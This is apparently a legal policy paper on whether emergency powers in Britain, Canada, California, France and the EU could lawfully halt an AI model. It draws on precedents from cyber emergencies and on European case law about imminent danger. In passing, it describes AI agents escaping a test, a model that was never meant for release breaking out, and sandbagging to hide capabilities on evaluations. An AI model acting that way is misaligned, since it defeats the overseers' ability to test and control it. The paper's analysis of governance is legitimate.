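The EU has less need than most governments to stretch these instruments, because the Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model under the AI Act. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later, although developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that defies a withdrawal order risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than the fines under the emergency laws of Britain, Canada or California. In the live-incident case, the Commission should therefore begin with the AI Act, and a developer could point to the Act to argue that Article 122 was unnecessary. The Council's best answer would be that Article 122 is faster, since the Commission would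 normally question the developer or evaluate the model before ordering a withdrawal under the Act. The Act also generally excludes research and development on a model before its release, so an order to stop a training run would still need another legal basis, most likely in national law.

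## Has emergency law been used in technological crises before?

Since 2018, several governments have declared general emergencies over cyberattacks, so digital disruption can meet legal conditions written for fires and floods. Officials mostly used the powers to bring money, staff and equipment to the victims. None of the declarations described here ordered a private company to stop running a technology, and no government appears to have declared a general emergency over an AI system. It is therefore untested whether these powers allow officials to order a halt.

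The table covers attacks on public bodies. Most involved ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them.

| Emergency | What set it off | What officials used it for | How long, and with what result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2018 | Ransomware in the state transport department | National Guard, help from other states, a single command | The Guard left after a week; 80% of systems were back 31 days after the attack |
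| Louisiana, 2019 | Malware in three school systems | State and National Guard cyber experts | Due to last four weeks; the state declared further cyber emergencies later |
| Anhalt-Bitterfeld, Germany, 2021 | Ransomware that stopped the district from paying welfare benefits | Outside help, including from the army | Almost seven months, while the district rebuilt its network |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | Attacks on more than 20 public institutions | An emergency plan and money to carry it out | No fixed end date; another attack hit public hospitals within weeks |
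| Louisiana, from December 2023 | The threat of further attacks on public bodies | Faster procurement, cooperation between agencies, a price cap | Renewed every 30 days, until at least September 2026 |
| St Paul, Minnesota, 2025 | Ransomware in the city's network | National Guard cyber specialists, faster spending | The council extended it by up to 90 days; the city did not pay the ransom |
| Suisun City, California, 2026 | Malware that disrupted emergency calls and dispatch | Support for the city's response | City Hall was still closed five days later; the county took over dispatch |
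| Lincoln County, Nebraska, 2026 | A cyber incident that disrupted phones | National Guard cyber help | County offices closed early, but emergency calls still worked |

### How serious did the disruption have to be?

In Colorado, the harm was much smaller than in the live-incident case. The Colorado Sun (2020) reports that the ransomware appeared on 21 February 2018 and blocked the systems the transport department used to pay staff and suppliers about $100 million a month. Traffic cameras and alerts ran separately and kept working. Debbi Blyth, the state's chief information security officer, said the attack would have been a public-safety event if it had reached those traffic systems. The governor declared an emergency anyway, and the National Governors Association (2019) calls the declaration the first of its kind.

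*The governor and disaster emergencies* (2018), a section of the Colorado Revised Statutes, required the governor to find that a disaster had occurred or was imminent. The same power covers more familiar hazards. The cyberattack is the first entry for 2018 in the Colorado State Library's index of the governor's orders, and most of the entries after it are for wildfires.

If a failed payroll system can count as a disaster, cancelled surgery at several hospitals should count too. But Colorado's declaration is weak legal authority for that, because nobody had a reason to contest it. The state was asking for help with its own computers, and no company lost business because of the order. No court appears to have reviewed any of the declarations in the table. A developer that lost its customers to a halt order would probably immediately challenge whether the situation legally counted as a disaster.

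Costa Rica's emergency is a closer match, because it came to cover a cyberattack on health care. The Government of Costa Rica's *Decreto Nº 43542-MP-MICITT* (2022), published on 11 May, relied on a general emergency law that covers risks of both natural and human origin. Criminals had attacked the finance ministry in April and then other public bodies. On 31 May, a second group attacked the agency that runs the public hospitals. The agency took its systems offline, and thousands of patients lost appointments. The emergency was already in force, so the government did not have to decide whether the attack on the hospitals alone would have justified one.

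Louisiana's emergency statute expressly mentions breaches of cybersecurity, so its governors had less need to argue that it covered them. In 2019 the governor cited "severe, intentional" breaches in three school districts that could also compromise other public and private bodies, according to Security Magazine's *Louisiana Declares State of Emergency Over Three Cyberattacks in School Districts* (2019). Later orders repeat the word "intentional". A governor responding to AI agents that had escaped from a test would have to omit that word, or a developer could argue that the order described a different event.

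An attack on a private company can also lead to a general emergency. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline to the US East Coast after a ransomware attack, and several governors declared emergencies. They were responding to the fuel shortage, so they did not need to show that hacking was itself a disaster. A British minister in the live-incident case would similarly rely on the cancelled operations rather than the AI's behaviour.

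The declarations took days, but in the live-incident case the government has hours to order a halt. Colorado's came eight days after the ransomware appeared, St Paul's four days after the city detected its attack, and Anhalt-Bitterfeld's after three.

### What officials did with the powers

Blyth wanted an emergency declared mainly because it would give her the National Guard's cyber specialists. Her team had restored the transport department's systems after a week, but the attackers, who had left other tools on the computers, were back the next morning. About half a dozen Guard members arrived the day after the declaration. State emergency managers took over scheduling, meals and drinking water, and at the peak about 130 people were working on the problem each day. They had the attack under control by 6 March. McNeil (2019), in *What Colorado learned from treating a cyberattack like a disaster*,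 adds that the declaration let Colorado call on workers from other states, who helped reinstall software on the infected machines.

Louisiana's first declaration served much the same purpose. It made state resources available to the schools and brought in experts from the National Guard and state police, according to the Louisiana Governor's Office. The Associated Press (2019) reported that it would run until 21 August unless the governor ended it sooner. The Costa Rica News explains that Costa Rica's decree let the national emergencies commission draw up a plan and allocate money to the affected institutions. A later decree from MICITT, the country's technology ministry, quotes a clause of the 2022 decree addressed to ministries, state companies and municipalities.

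The Louisiana Governor's Office's *Executive Order Number 26-075* (2026), part of an emergency that began in December 2023, suspends the state's procurement laws where following them would delay the response, so an agency can hire a security firm without the usual bidding. It also directs public bodies to cooperate, keep data confidential and follow the law on notifying people about breaches. The only new requirement for private firms is that they not charge more than they did just before the emergency unless their costs have risen.

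The price cap comes from Louisiana's general disaster statute, and its purpose is clearer after a hurricane, when a shop might triple the price of bottled water. The cap shows that an emergency declared over computers can bind private companies. But limiting what a company may charge for a service is much less restrictive than forbidding the company to offer it.

A government can also arrange much of this help in advance. After a cyberattack in 2025, Nevada brought in outside investigators and recovery teams within hours under its insurance and existing contracts, according to the Nevada Governor's Technology Office's *Nevada completes 28 day recovery from statewide cyber incident*. Declarations can still help pay for the response afterwards. On 5 December 2026, MPR News' *Gov. Walz authorizes state disaster aid for Winona County cyberattacks* reported that Minnesota would help Winona County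 with the cost of attacks from January and April.

### Has AI caused a declaration yet?

The public accounts of the 2026 declarations give no indication that an AI system was out of control. SC Media's *Suisun City, Calif. grapples with cyber incident amid rise in attacks* (2026) reports that malware infected the city's network early on 7 August and that there were signs of ransomware. Two months later, Nebraska's governor signed an emergency proclamation over an incident in Lincoln County, NewsRadio 1110 KFAB (2026) reported. *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones* (Topping, 2026) describes disrupted phones and closed offices, which are ordinary effects of an attack on a local government.

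On 23 October, Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, ordered officials to write a statewide plan for preventing and responding to AI-related cyberattacks, according to the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026). The order was a planning directive and did not declare an emergency.

AI is also making ordinary computer problems more common. Quinlan (2026), in *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*, reports figures from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that advises state and local governments. The number of newly disclosed software flaws rose from about 4,300 in October 2025 to about 17,000 in October 2026, partly because of better AI tools for finding them. About 90% of the flaws are not practically exploitable, but each can mean another update to test and install. The Center's experts want governments to treat outages as a "new normal".

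That advice makes sense for an IT department but could be awkward for emergency law, which assumes a departure from normal conditions. Louisiana has gone furthest in making cyber emergencies routine. Its governor renewed the cyber emergency eight times between January and August 2026, according to the Louisiana Office of State Register's list. An earlier cyber emergency was already being renewed in mid-2023, when the Louisiana Governor's Office's *Proclamation Number 123 JBE 2023* (2023) cited a December 2019 attack on New Orleans.

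*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that fear of AI could accustom officials to invoking emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Louisiana's measures give that warning some support, although they are so mild that few people would have noticed them. Renewing such measures every 30 days would attract far more attention if they kept a popular AI model offline.

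### Why nobody ordered a company to stop

The victims usually owned the infected machines, so they could switch them off without special powers. Suisun City shut down its whole network to contain the malware and preserve evidence. *Security incidents* (2018), another section of the Colorado Revised Statutes, already let the state's security chief suspend computer systems during an incident. But it covers only public agencies' systems, so it would not let an official disconnect a commercial data centre.

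These cases also rarely involved a company that officials could order to stop. In November 2018, US prosecutors charged two Iranian men over the Colorado attack, but they were still at large more than a year later, and a governor's order would not have stopped them. In a live AI incident, a known developer controls the model and could withdraw it. Officials in the earlier cases had little use for a halt order, so the absence of such orders is only weak evidence that the powers cannot support one.

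In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and the mayor of Portland, Oregon, declared an emergency because the city's systems were affected. CrowdStrike had already withdrawn the update, within about an hour and a half of releasing it, so the mayor had nothing to halt and the remaining work was repairing computers.

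Colorado's experience also suggests a practical problem for anyone who issues a halt order. The department had stored its network diagrams on machines that the ransomware encrypted, and staff had to redraw them from memory, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Planning in place, availability of offline backups, and coordination* (2019). A data centre could face the same problem if it stored its only record of which machines run which model on its own network. The attackers' return is also a warning that if a government lifted a halt as soon as the hospitals reopened, some of the agents might have survived.

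### Possible counterexamples

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered private companies to stop during a computer failure. On 13 November 2026 it halted flights across the country for about five hours after an update crashed the network that connects the air traffic control system, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). More than 10,000 flights were late, and officials saw no sign of a cyberattack (Konkel, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*, 2026). But the FAA routinely manages the airspace and did not need a general emergency to close it. It also stopped the airlines that depended on the broken network, whereas an AI halt order would stop the technology causing the harm.

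The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 is more like a halt order. Two of the aircraft had crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and the FAA issued an emergency order that barred US airlines from flying the plane. The ban lasted 20 months. It too came from aviation law, under which the FAA had approved the aircraft and could demand changes before it flew again. No American agency has a comparable role for AI models.

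France's TikTok ban in New Caledonia is the best counterexample involving general crisis powers, because the government blocked a private online service that had no connection to terrorism. However, the government was responding to riots, and TikTok was working normally. The local telecoms operator cut off access, so the government did not have to make TikTok do anything. The Conseil d'État later annulled the ban.

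Governments have used general emergency powers to respond to failing computers and, during the pandemic, to close private businesses, but they do not seem to have done both in the same emergency. In the United States, a developer could cite this lack of precedent as a reason to doubt the power, much as three Supreme Court justices did with President Trump's tariffs. A governor could reasonably reply that closing thousands of businesses over a virus was also new in 2020, and that Pennsylvania's highest court upheld it within weeks.

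## Does a catastrophe that has not yet happened count as an emergency?

A catastrophe that has not yet happened can count as an emergency if the danger is close and the government has good evidence of it. In the warning case, testers say that a model due for release in three weeks could let a small group disable a power grid. British ministers and California's governor could probably delay that release briefly, but Canada's cabinet and the French government probably could not. In the long-run case, where many experts expect catastrophe within years, none of the four governments could lawfully order a halt under general emergency law.

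Governments often declare emergencies over forecasts. A US governor who bans driving before a snowstorm relies on a forecast, but meteorologists can say roughly when the snow will arrive, and anyone can check their past accuracy. AI testers have a much shorter record, and the experts who fear a more distant catastrophe cannot give a date. A government that relied on the testers or these experts would therefore depend heavily on how its emergency law describes future harm.

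### How the laws describe harm that has not arrived

The table includes Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets European governments suspend some rights in an emergency.

| Law | Words for harm still to come | How soon? | How likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | An emergency "is about to occur"; a situation "threatens" damage that it "may cause" | Soon, with no number of days | No figure |
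| Canada, public welfare emergency | A "real or imminent" disaster or accident that "may result" in danger | The accident must be close, but the harm can follow later | No figure, but cabinet needs reasonable grounds |
| California, state of emergency | "Extreme peril" to people and property | The peril must exist now, but the harm needs no date | No figure |
| France, state of emergency | "Imminent peril" from serious breaches of public order, or a public calamity | Close for disorder; a calamity must have begun | No figure |
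| France, exceptional circumstances | Particularly serious events | The events must have begun | No figure |
| European Convention, Article 15 | An emergency "threatening the life of the nation" | Judges require it to be "actual or imminent" | No figure, but the danger must be credible |

The British *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* allows for future harm in two ways. Under section 21, an emergency need not have begun, but it must at least be about to occur. Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage, so the damage can come later than the emergency. A river rising towards a town is already an emergency before any house floods. A minister could argue that a dangerous model about to be released is an emergency in the same sense.

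The developer's lawyers would have two good replies. First, under section 19, a situation threatens human welfare "only if" it involves, causes or may cause one of the listed harms. Meeting this test is necessary but not sufficient, so a judge could still decide that a remote possibility of harm is not a threat. Second, Part 1 of the Act requires public bodies to have plans for acting when an emergency "is likely to occur", but Parliament used the stricter phrase "about to occur" for the emergency powers in Part 2. A court would probably assume that the difference was deliberate.

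California's definition comes closest to covering a forecast. Its examples of conditions that can cause extreme peril include the governor's warning of a predicted earthquake or volcanic eruption. An AI developer would argue that the legislature accepted predictions only for those hazards. The governor could reply that the list is open-ended.

### How European judges read "imminent"

The fullest discussion of imminence comes from cases about Article 15. A halt order would seldom need Article 15, because the Convention already lets governments restrict, in the public interest, how companies use their property. But a national judge interpreting "about to occur" might well consult these cases, since they also concern governments that acted before the worst had happened. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), Article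 15 also requires the crisis to be so exceptional that normal restrictions are plainly inadequate.

In 1957 Ireland detained Gerard Lawless for five months without trial on suspicion of working with the IRA. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on his complaint in 1961, interpreting "threatening the life of the nation" to mean an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It accepted that Ireland faced such a crisis, even though public institutions were still working more or less normally. A secret army was operating in the country and across the border, and its attacks had been increasing since the previous autumn. A deadly ambush in early July, just before a politically sensitive date, showed that the danger was imminent.

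A government can therefore act while daily life continues. But all of those facts concerned attackers who already existed and had already killed people. One judge, in a separate opinion extracted on Lexploria, would also have included a situation that "imperils or might imperil" the normal operation of public policy. The Court did not adopt that wording.

In the Greek case, the government could not prove its forecast. Army officers seized power in Athens in April 1967, suspended much of the constitution and said the country was in danger from communists. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before the Court did. The regime gave the Commission a list of 36 illegal organisations and details of more than 30 bomb explosions, one of which had killed a woman. According to the Commission's *Denmark v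 Greece I*, the members who heard the evidence concluded that the authorities could control the bombs and the illegal groups with normal measures, and that the regime had not shown that there was an emergency either on the day of the coup or later.

Any government that had halted an AI system would be tempted to use one of the regime's arguments. A security chief testified that "as long as the present surveillance exists, no danger exists", but that the illegal groups would become fully active if the surveillance stopped. A minister could similarly claim that nothing had gone wrong because the halt was working. This may be true, but a court cannot test it by watching what happens during the halt, so the minister would need separate evidence of what the model could do.

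The most helpful ruling for a government that wants to act early is the European Court of Human Rights' 2009 judgment in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK suspended part of the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. The detainees argued that the emergency was neither actual nor imminent, because al-Qaeda had not attacked in Britain when the government took the power. The court disagreed, because terrorists might have struck at any time without warning and a state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike" before it protects people. The court looked mainly at what the government had known when it acted, but added that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown the danger to be very real.

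The government still lost most of the case. The judges agreed with Britain's highest court that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners, since British citizens posed the same kind of threat. A developer could make a similar complaint if ministers blocked its model while a rival sold one that was just as dangerous.

The same judgment quotes two stricter views of what danger is sufficient. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had said that "general appeals to an increased risk" were not enough and that Britain should produce detailed information about a real and imminent danger. The Siracusa Principles, which 31 international lawyers drew up in 1984, would not allow a government to suspend rights "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Neither view binds the Court, but a developer would quote both.

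The bombings came more than three and a half years after the detentions began, so an "imminent" attack can be a long way off. But people who wanted to attack Britain might have done so on any day in those years. The warning case would be roughly similar, because the catastrophe could happen on any day from the release onward. In the long-run case, the system that the experts fear may not exist yet, in which case the catastrophe could not happen tomorrow. That difference explains most of the verdicts below.

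### Would the warning case qualify?

In the UK, the release date would help ministers considerably because they could name the day the danger would begin. Disabling the grid would disrupt the supply of energy and could cost lives, both harms listed in section 19. It is uncertain whether an emergency three weeks away is "about to occur", but three days before the release a judge would find it easier to agree that it is than on the day the testers reported.

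Necessity would be fairly easy to show, because no existing British law clearly lets a minister delay a release. Urgency would be harder. Parliament passed the steelworks Act of 2025 in one day, so three weeks should be long enough to pass a short bill. If ministers made regulations at once, the developer could fairly accuse them of avoiding Parliament. Ministers would do better to introduce a bill immediately and use Part 2 only if the bill had not become law a few days before the release.

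Proportionality would probably limit ministers to postponing the release until someone had retested the model or the grid operators had fixed the weakness. Ministers could also write the regulations so that the ban would end if the developer promised to wait for the retest. Ireland did something similar in 1957, when it promised to free any detainee who undertook to obey the law and freed Lawless after he gave such an undertaking.

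An order to stop training the model would be harder to defend, because the testers' finding is about what customers might do with the model, and customers cannot use a model that stays inside the company. Ministers could cite the July 2026 break-in, which came mostly from a model OpenAI never meant to release, but they would need evidence that this developer's model might also escape.

So British ministers could probably postpone the release, at least in the final days, but probably could not stop the training. The order would also protect the British grid less than it seems to, because if the developer released the model in other countries, a group abroad could use it to attack Britain.

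California's governor would have an easier task. "Peril" means exposure to danger, so the governor would not have to show that any damage had begun, and the state's Act has no last-resort test like Canada's. The governor would need evidence that the Californian grid was at risk and that the problem was too large for a single city or county. California's appeal courts have read these powers broadly since 2020, and the developer may well be based in the state. The main weakness is that no one has an established role in judging the forecast. For earthquakes, a council of scientists advises California officials on whether a prediction is sound. If the governor could assemble a similar panel for the model within three weeks, an order delaying the release would probably survive a first challenge.

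Canada's Act fits the warning case badly. Neither a deliberate attack on the grid nor a scheduled release of the model would be the accident that a public welfare emergency requires. Cabinet might instead claim a public order emergency based on sabotage. That definition covers activities directed towards sabotage or in support of it, but nobody has yet planned an attack, and the developer only wants to sell its model. A possible attack by an unknown group would also be weaker evidence than the weapons police seized at Coutts, which the courts found insufficient. Cabinet could probably not declare an emergency unless investigators found people preparing to use the model in an attack.

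France's government would probably fail too. A state of emergency requires serious disorder or a calamity, and a calamity that may happen next month does not yet qualify. The doctrine of exceptional circumstances covers events that are already endangering people, and a testing laboratory's report would hardly count. The new national security alert is more promising because it requires only a present threat. A credible threat to the grid could meet that condition, but an alert gives the government no power over the developer. France would also have time to ask the European Commission to use its powers under the AI Act, which makes it harder to argue that ordinary law is inadequate.

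### What evidence would a court believe?

The favourable conclusions about Britain and California assume that a judge would believe the testers. The claim in the warning case is easier to prove than a prediction that AI will escape human control, because it is narrower. Testers could build a copy of the grid's control system, have people with modest skills use the model to attack it, and record whether they shut the system down. A judge could understand that result without knowing much about AI.

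The developer's lawyers would exploit weaknesses in the test results. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and that independent evaluators confirm few of the developers' own results. A laboratory copy of the grid might lack the alarms and human operators that protect the real one, so the test could exaggerate the danger. The test could also understate the danger through "sandbagging", which the House of Lords Library describes as a model performing worse on a test to hide what it can do.

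A report by the developer would be more persuasive, because the company loses money by admitting that its product is dangerous. But such reports often describe uncertainty. In its warning about Astra, for example, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. A judge might accept that as a reason for more testing but not for a ban. Ministers should also consider that if a candid report leads directly to a halt order, other developers may write less candid ones.

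In the warning case, the finding comes from a government institute that does not profit from the model's release, so a judge would probably take its technical opinion seriously. But the institute belongs to the same government that wants the order. The Greek regime also relied heavily on its own officials, who did not persuade the Commission. Britain did better in 2001 because it let judges examine its evidence, partly in closed session. All but one of the national judges who heard the case accepted that the danger was credible. A government could also use closed sessions to show judges test results that would help attackers if published. Its case would be stronger still if outside experts could repeat the test.

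Evidence about the model alone would leave gaps. To connect the release with a serious risk to the public, the government would need to show that:

- the model can give a small group the ability to disable the grid;
- the developer's safeguards would not reliably stop such a group from using it;
- no model already on sale would help the group just as much;
- the grid's operators could not fix the weakness before the release.

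A government in a hurry might neglect the last point. If engineers could protect the grid in ten days, ordering them to do so would be less drastic than blocking the model, and the developer would argue this in court.

### Why the long-run case fails

In the long-run case, even good evidence of danger would not be enough, and the most obvious obstacle is that the catastrophe has no date. British ministers could not say that a catastrophe expected within several years is "about to occur", or that they urgently need rules that Parliament would have time to debate. Arguing that AI development is already a "situation" that threatens serious damage would make "about to occur" almost meaningless, because many present situations might eventually lead to disaster. Canada's Act requires a temporary situation, and its public welfare provisions also require a real or imminent accident. The French government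 would have no event to rely on.

California's wording is the most flexible, but the state's approach to earthquakes suggests that its law would not cover a long-term forecast of catastrophe. Seismologists think that a major earthquake will probably strike the San Francisco Bay Area within a few decades, yet governors have not kept the state under a permanent emergency in response. California addresses the long-term danger through building codes and planning, and reserves emergency powers for an earthquake that has happened or that scientists think is near. A court would probably expect the state to treat a long-term forecast about AI the same way.

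Experts also disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues considered loss of control increasingly plausible but found no consensus about which capabilities could lead to it or what the best warning signs were. In October 2025, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, included AI systems that evade human control among "potential future risks", but stressed that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. Two months later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to escape control were improving. According to the House of Lords Library, experts agreed at the time that AI systems could not yet undermine human control but disagreed about when that might change.

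Experts agreed more about the direction of AI progress than about what it would lead to, and the July break-in did not show how likely a catastrophe is.

Disagreement about the danger would not by itself defeat a government in court. In the British terrorism case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted Britain's assessment even though Lord Hoffmann, one of the country's most senior judges, did not think al-Qaeda threatened the life of the nation, and no other European government had suspended rights in response to the same danger. But Lord Hoffmann accepted that the terrorists existed and might attack, and doubted only how much damage they could do to the nation as a whole. In the long-run case, experts disagree about whether the dangerous system will ever exist.

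The most difficult obstacle is that the danger comes from the technology's progress rather than from anything one company has done. The House of Lords Library explains that people could lose control gradually, without any AI system resisting them. Companies might hand over more and more decisions because their competitors were doing so, until nobody could properly check the results. There might never be a day when a minister could say the emergency had begun. Each step would be small and lawful, so an order against any one company would do little to reduce the danger. An order against all of them would be easier to justify as a response to the risk, but much harder to justify as temporary.

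Section 5 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, in Part 1, lets ministers order certain public bodies to carry out their functions to prevent an emergency, even if the emergency is not imminent. With the approval of both Houses, a minister could perhaps use this power to make hospitals and councils prepare for attacks by AI agents. But the power covers only listed bodies, such as councils, police forces and parts of the health service. AI developers are not listed, so ministers could not use it to stop a training run.

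### Should courts read these laws more broadly?

The best argument for a broader reading is the size of the possible loss. If releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing 100,000 deaths, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, far more than in most of the floods and storms for which governments declare emergencies. Supporters could add that Parliament wrote "may cause" rather than "will probably cause", and that delaying a release for a few weeks would do little harm in comparison.

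They could also argue that waiting for visible harm makes less sense for AI than for a flood. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. If a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can recall every copy. In such cases, the last chance to prevent the harm comes well before it occurs, so a law that applied only afterwards would be too late to prevent it. The European judges accepted a similar point when they said a state need not wait for disaster.

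Opponents can reply that almost any powerful technology would qualify under this reasoning. Research on dangerous viruses, cheap DNA synthesis and nuclear power all have some small chance of causing enormous harm. If multiplying that chance by the number of possible deaths were enough, ministers could suspend any of these activities by regulation whenever they liked, usually relying on estimates from their own advisers. The calculation also leaves out how soon the harm might occur, although emergency powers exist mainly because a legislature may not be able to act soon enough. When there are years in which to act, a last-resort test favours an ordinary Act.

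The opponents have the better argument about the long-run case, but their objection is weaker in the warning case. A court could reasonably accept a lower probability when the possible harm is very great, as long as it still insisted on urgency. It could also measure urgency by how soon the government would lose its last chance to prevent the harm, even if the harm might come months later. In the warning case, that chance could disappear on the day of the release, particularly if the developer planned to publish the weights, while nobody can yet say when it will disappear in the long-run case. The long-run case would become a warning case if experts could show that a particular training run was likely to produce a system its developer could not control, because the government would then have a company to address and a date by which to act.

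## Could an emergency halt last as long as the risk?

General emergency law could probably keep a model offline for several weeks, and in some countries for 90 days. A three-year halt would be much harder to sustain. British ministers would have to make 37 sets of regulations in a row and win 74 parliamentary votes. California's governor would need no votes, but would have to keep defending the claim that the state was in extreme peril.

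### How long would the proposed halts last?

The shortest proposals are for waiting periods rather than halts. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that after training a much more capable model, a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. A regulator could lengthen the wait. The developer could still use the new model for other work and continue research with older models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

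An open letter in March 2023 called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Other proposals have no end date. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the UK Parliament, would ban the development of superintelligence permanently. It would also let a minister issue emergency directions lasting up to six months and renew them any number of times.

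People who want a longer halt disagree with Amodei about how much time safety research needs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

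### Two calendars

Suppose a government orders a halt on 1 March and can meet the other legal conditions throughout. The table shows what each law would require for a 90-day halt, which would end on 29 May, and for a three-year halt.

| Law | One period | 90 days | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Part 2 | 30 days | Two renewals; both Houses vote by 8 March, 7 April and 7 May | 36 renewals and 37 votes in each House |
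| Canada, public welfare | 90 days | No renewal; each House votes once, around mid-March | 12 renewals and 13 votes in each House |
| Canada, public order | 30 days | Two renewals and three votes in each House | 36 renewals and 37 votes in each House |
| California | No fixed limit | No vote | No vote |
| Pennsylvania | 21 days | The legislature must extend it by about 21 March | Only as long as the legislature keeps extending it |
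| US national emergency | One year | No vote | The president renews it twice, without a vote |
| France, state of emergency | 12 days | Parliament must pass an extension by about 12 March | Depends on how long each extension lasts |
| France, exceptional circumstances | Until a less restrictive measure is ready | No vote, but hard to justify | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Germany, police law | No fixed limit, but harder to justify over time | Probably needs a new statute | Needs a new statute |
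| EU, Article 122 | Set by the Council | One vote by governments | One vote, but hard to call temporary |

In the UK, three sets of regulations would cover the 90 days exactly. Under section 26, in *Part 2 Emergency powers*, the day on which the minister makes the regulations counts as the first of the 30. The minister would therefore have to sign the second set at the start of 31 March and the third at the start of 30 April. If the minister signed each renewal a day early to avoid a gap, the last two days would need a fourth set. The vote due by 7 April could also fall in the Easter break, and the Speakers would then have to recall both Houses.

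Losing a vote in either House would probably end a British halt, but not immediately. If ministers presented the regulations on 2 March and the Lords rejected them on 4 March, the regulations would stay in force until the end of 8 March unless ministers revoked them. Section 27's rules on approval also do not prevent ministers from making new regulations, so they could legally sign another set the morning after a defeat, although they would then need the approval of the House that had just refused it.

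A Canadian halt would end as soon as either House voted against it. Over 90 days, the government would have to win a vote in both Houses once in a public welfare emergency but three times in a public order emergency, whose powers suit a halt better.

Over three years, a small risk of defeat in each vote can become a large risk overall. If each of the 74 British votes had a 99% chance of success and the results were independent, ministers would have about a 48% chance of winning them all. Real votes are not independent, since a government with a secure majority might never lose in the Commons. But three years is long enough for a government to lose that majority, and the Lords could defeat it at any time.

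A general election would cause a different problem. Section 28 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* provides for recalling Parliament from a break, but there is no House of Commons to recall during an election campaign. Ministers could argue that the seven-day deadline for approval starts only when they can present the regulations to a Parliament. If a court agreed, the halt could continue for several weeks without a parliamentary vote.

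The courts might end a three-year halt before Parliament did. Every new set of British regulations must again meet the conditions in section 21, including urgency. By the second year, ministers would struggle to explain why they urgently needed rules that Parliament could have passed in the first.

### What happened when governments kept renewing

The Emergency Powers Act 1920 limited each British emergency to one month but let the King proclaim another. The Gazette (1926) dates that year's first proclamation to 30 April, a few days before the General Strike. The strike collapsed after nine days, but most coal miners stayed out, and the government renewed the emergency seven times. The August renewal came with a summons recalling Parliament.

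MPs approved the regulations every time. The October vote was 166 to 66, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Emergency Laws* (1926). Nearly half the miners had returned to work by 26 November, when the Home Secretary, William Joynson-Hicks, asked for the eighth approval. He told the Commons that he was asking "purely as a matter of precaution" (Hansard, 1926).

But the authorities were using the powers at least as much as before. The Home Secretary reported 511 prosecutions in the latest month, slightly more than in the month before. The Labour MP J. R. Clynes complained that officials had stopped 63 meetings in the three or four weeks after Joynson-Hicks wrote to chief constables in October, compared with 21 in the almost six months before that. On 2 December the government repealed most of its 39 regulations. The Attorney-General explained in Hansard a week later that it had kept some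 controls over coal, ports and utilities while the mines returned to normal.

France took longer to end its state of emergency and kept some of the powers afterwards. Parliament declared several extensions after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and the emergency lasted almost two years. In October 2017 Parliament passed a counter-terrorism law that made versions of several emergency measures permanent, including searches of homes and orders confining suspects to a particular area. The government could then end the emergency without losing all the powers it had come to rely on.

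American emergencies can last for decades, because a president can renew one every year without a vote and can veto a congressional resolution to end it. President Carter declared an emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than forty years later. These renewals mostly keep sanctions in place, which far fewer Americans notice than would notice the government switching off a popular AI model. The model's developer would also have a strong reason to sue.

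The British emergency had a natural end, because the miners eventually went back to work. A halt in the live-incident case might end similarly once the hospitals had recovered and the developer had fixed the model. If the government was worried about AI progress in general, there would be no such end point. The government would then be under pressure to do what France did and write the halt into ordinary law, or to keep renewing it as American presidents do.

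### A bridge to legislation, or a restart by default?

MPs debated the repeated renewal of emergency regulations when they examined the bill that became the 2004 Act (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 25*, 2004). Richard Allan, a Liberal Democrat, wanted to stop ministers from renewing the regulations at all. Oliver Heald, a Conservative, proposed a limit of 90 days for any one emergency. Both thought that a government needing more time should bring in a bill, and Allan pointed out that Parliament had passed a long anti-terrorism Act in well under 90 days in 2001.

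The minister, Douglas Alexander, replied that any limit would be arbitrary. He said an emergency might last only a few days beyond the limit, and an Act written during a crisis could be out of date by the time it passed. He thought the vote every 30 days was enough protection. He also said that the 1920 Act had allowed monthly renewals without further parliamentary approval, but the debates of 1926 contradict this. The committee rejected Heald's limit by nine votes to seven.

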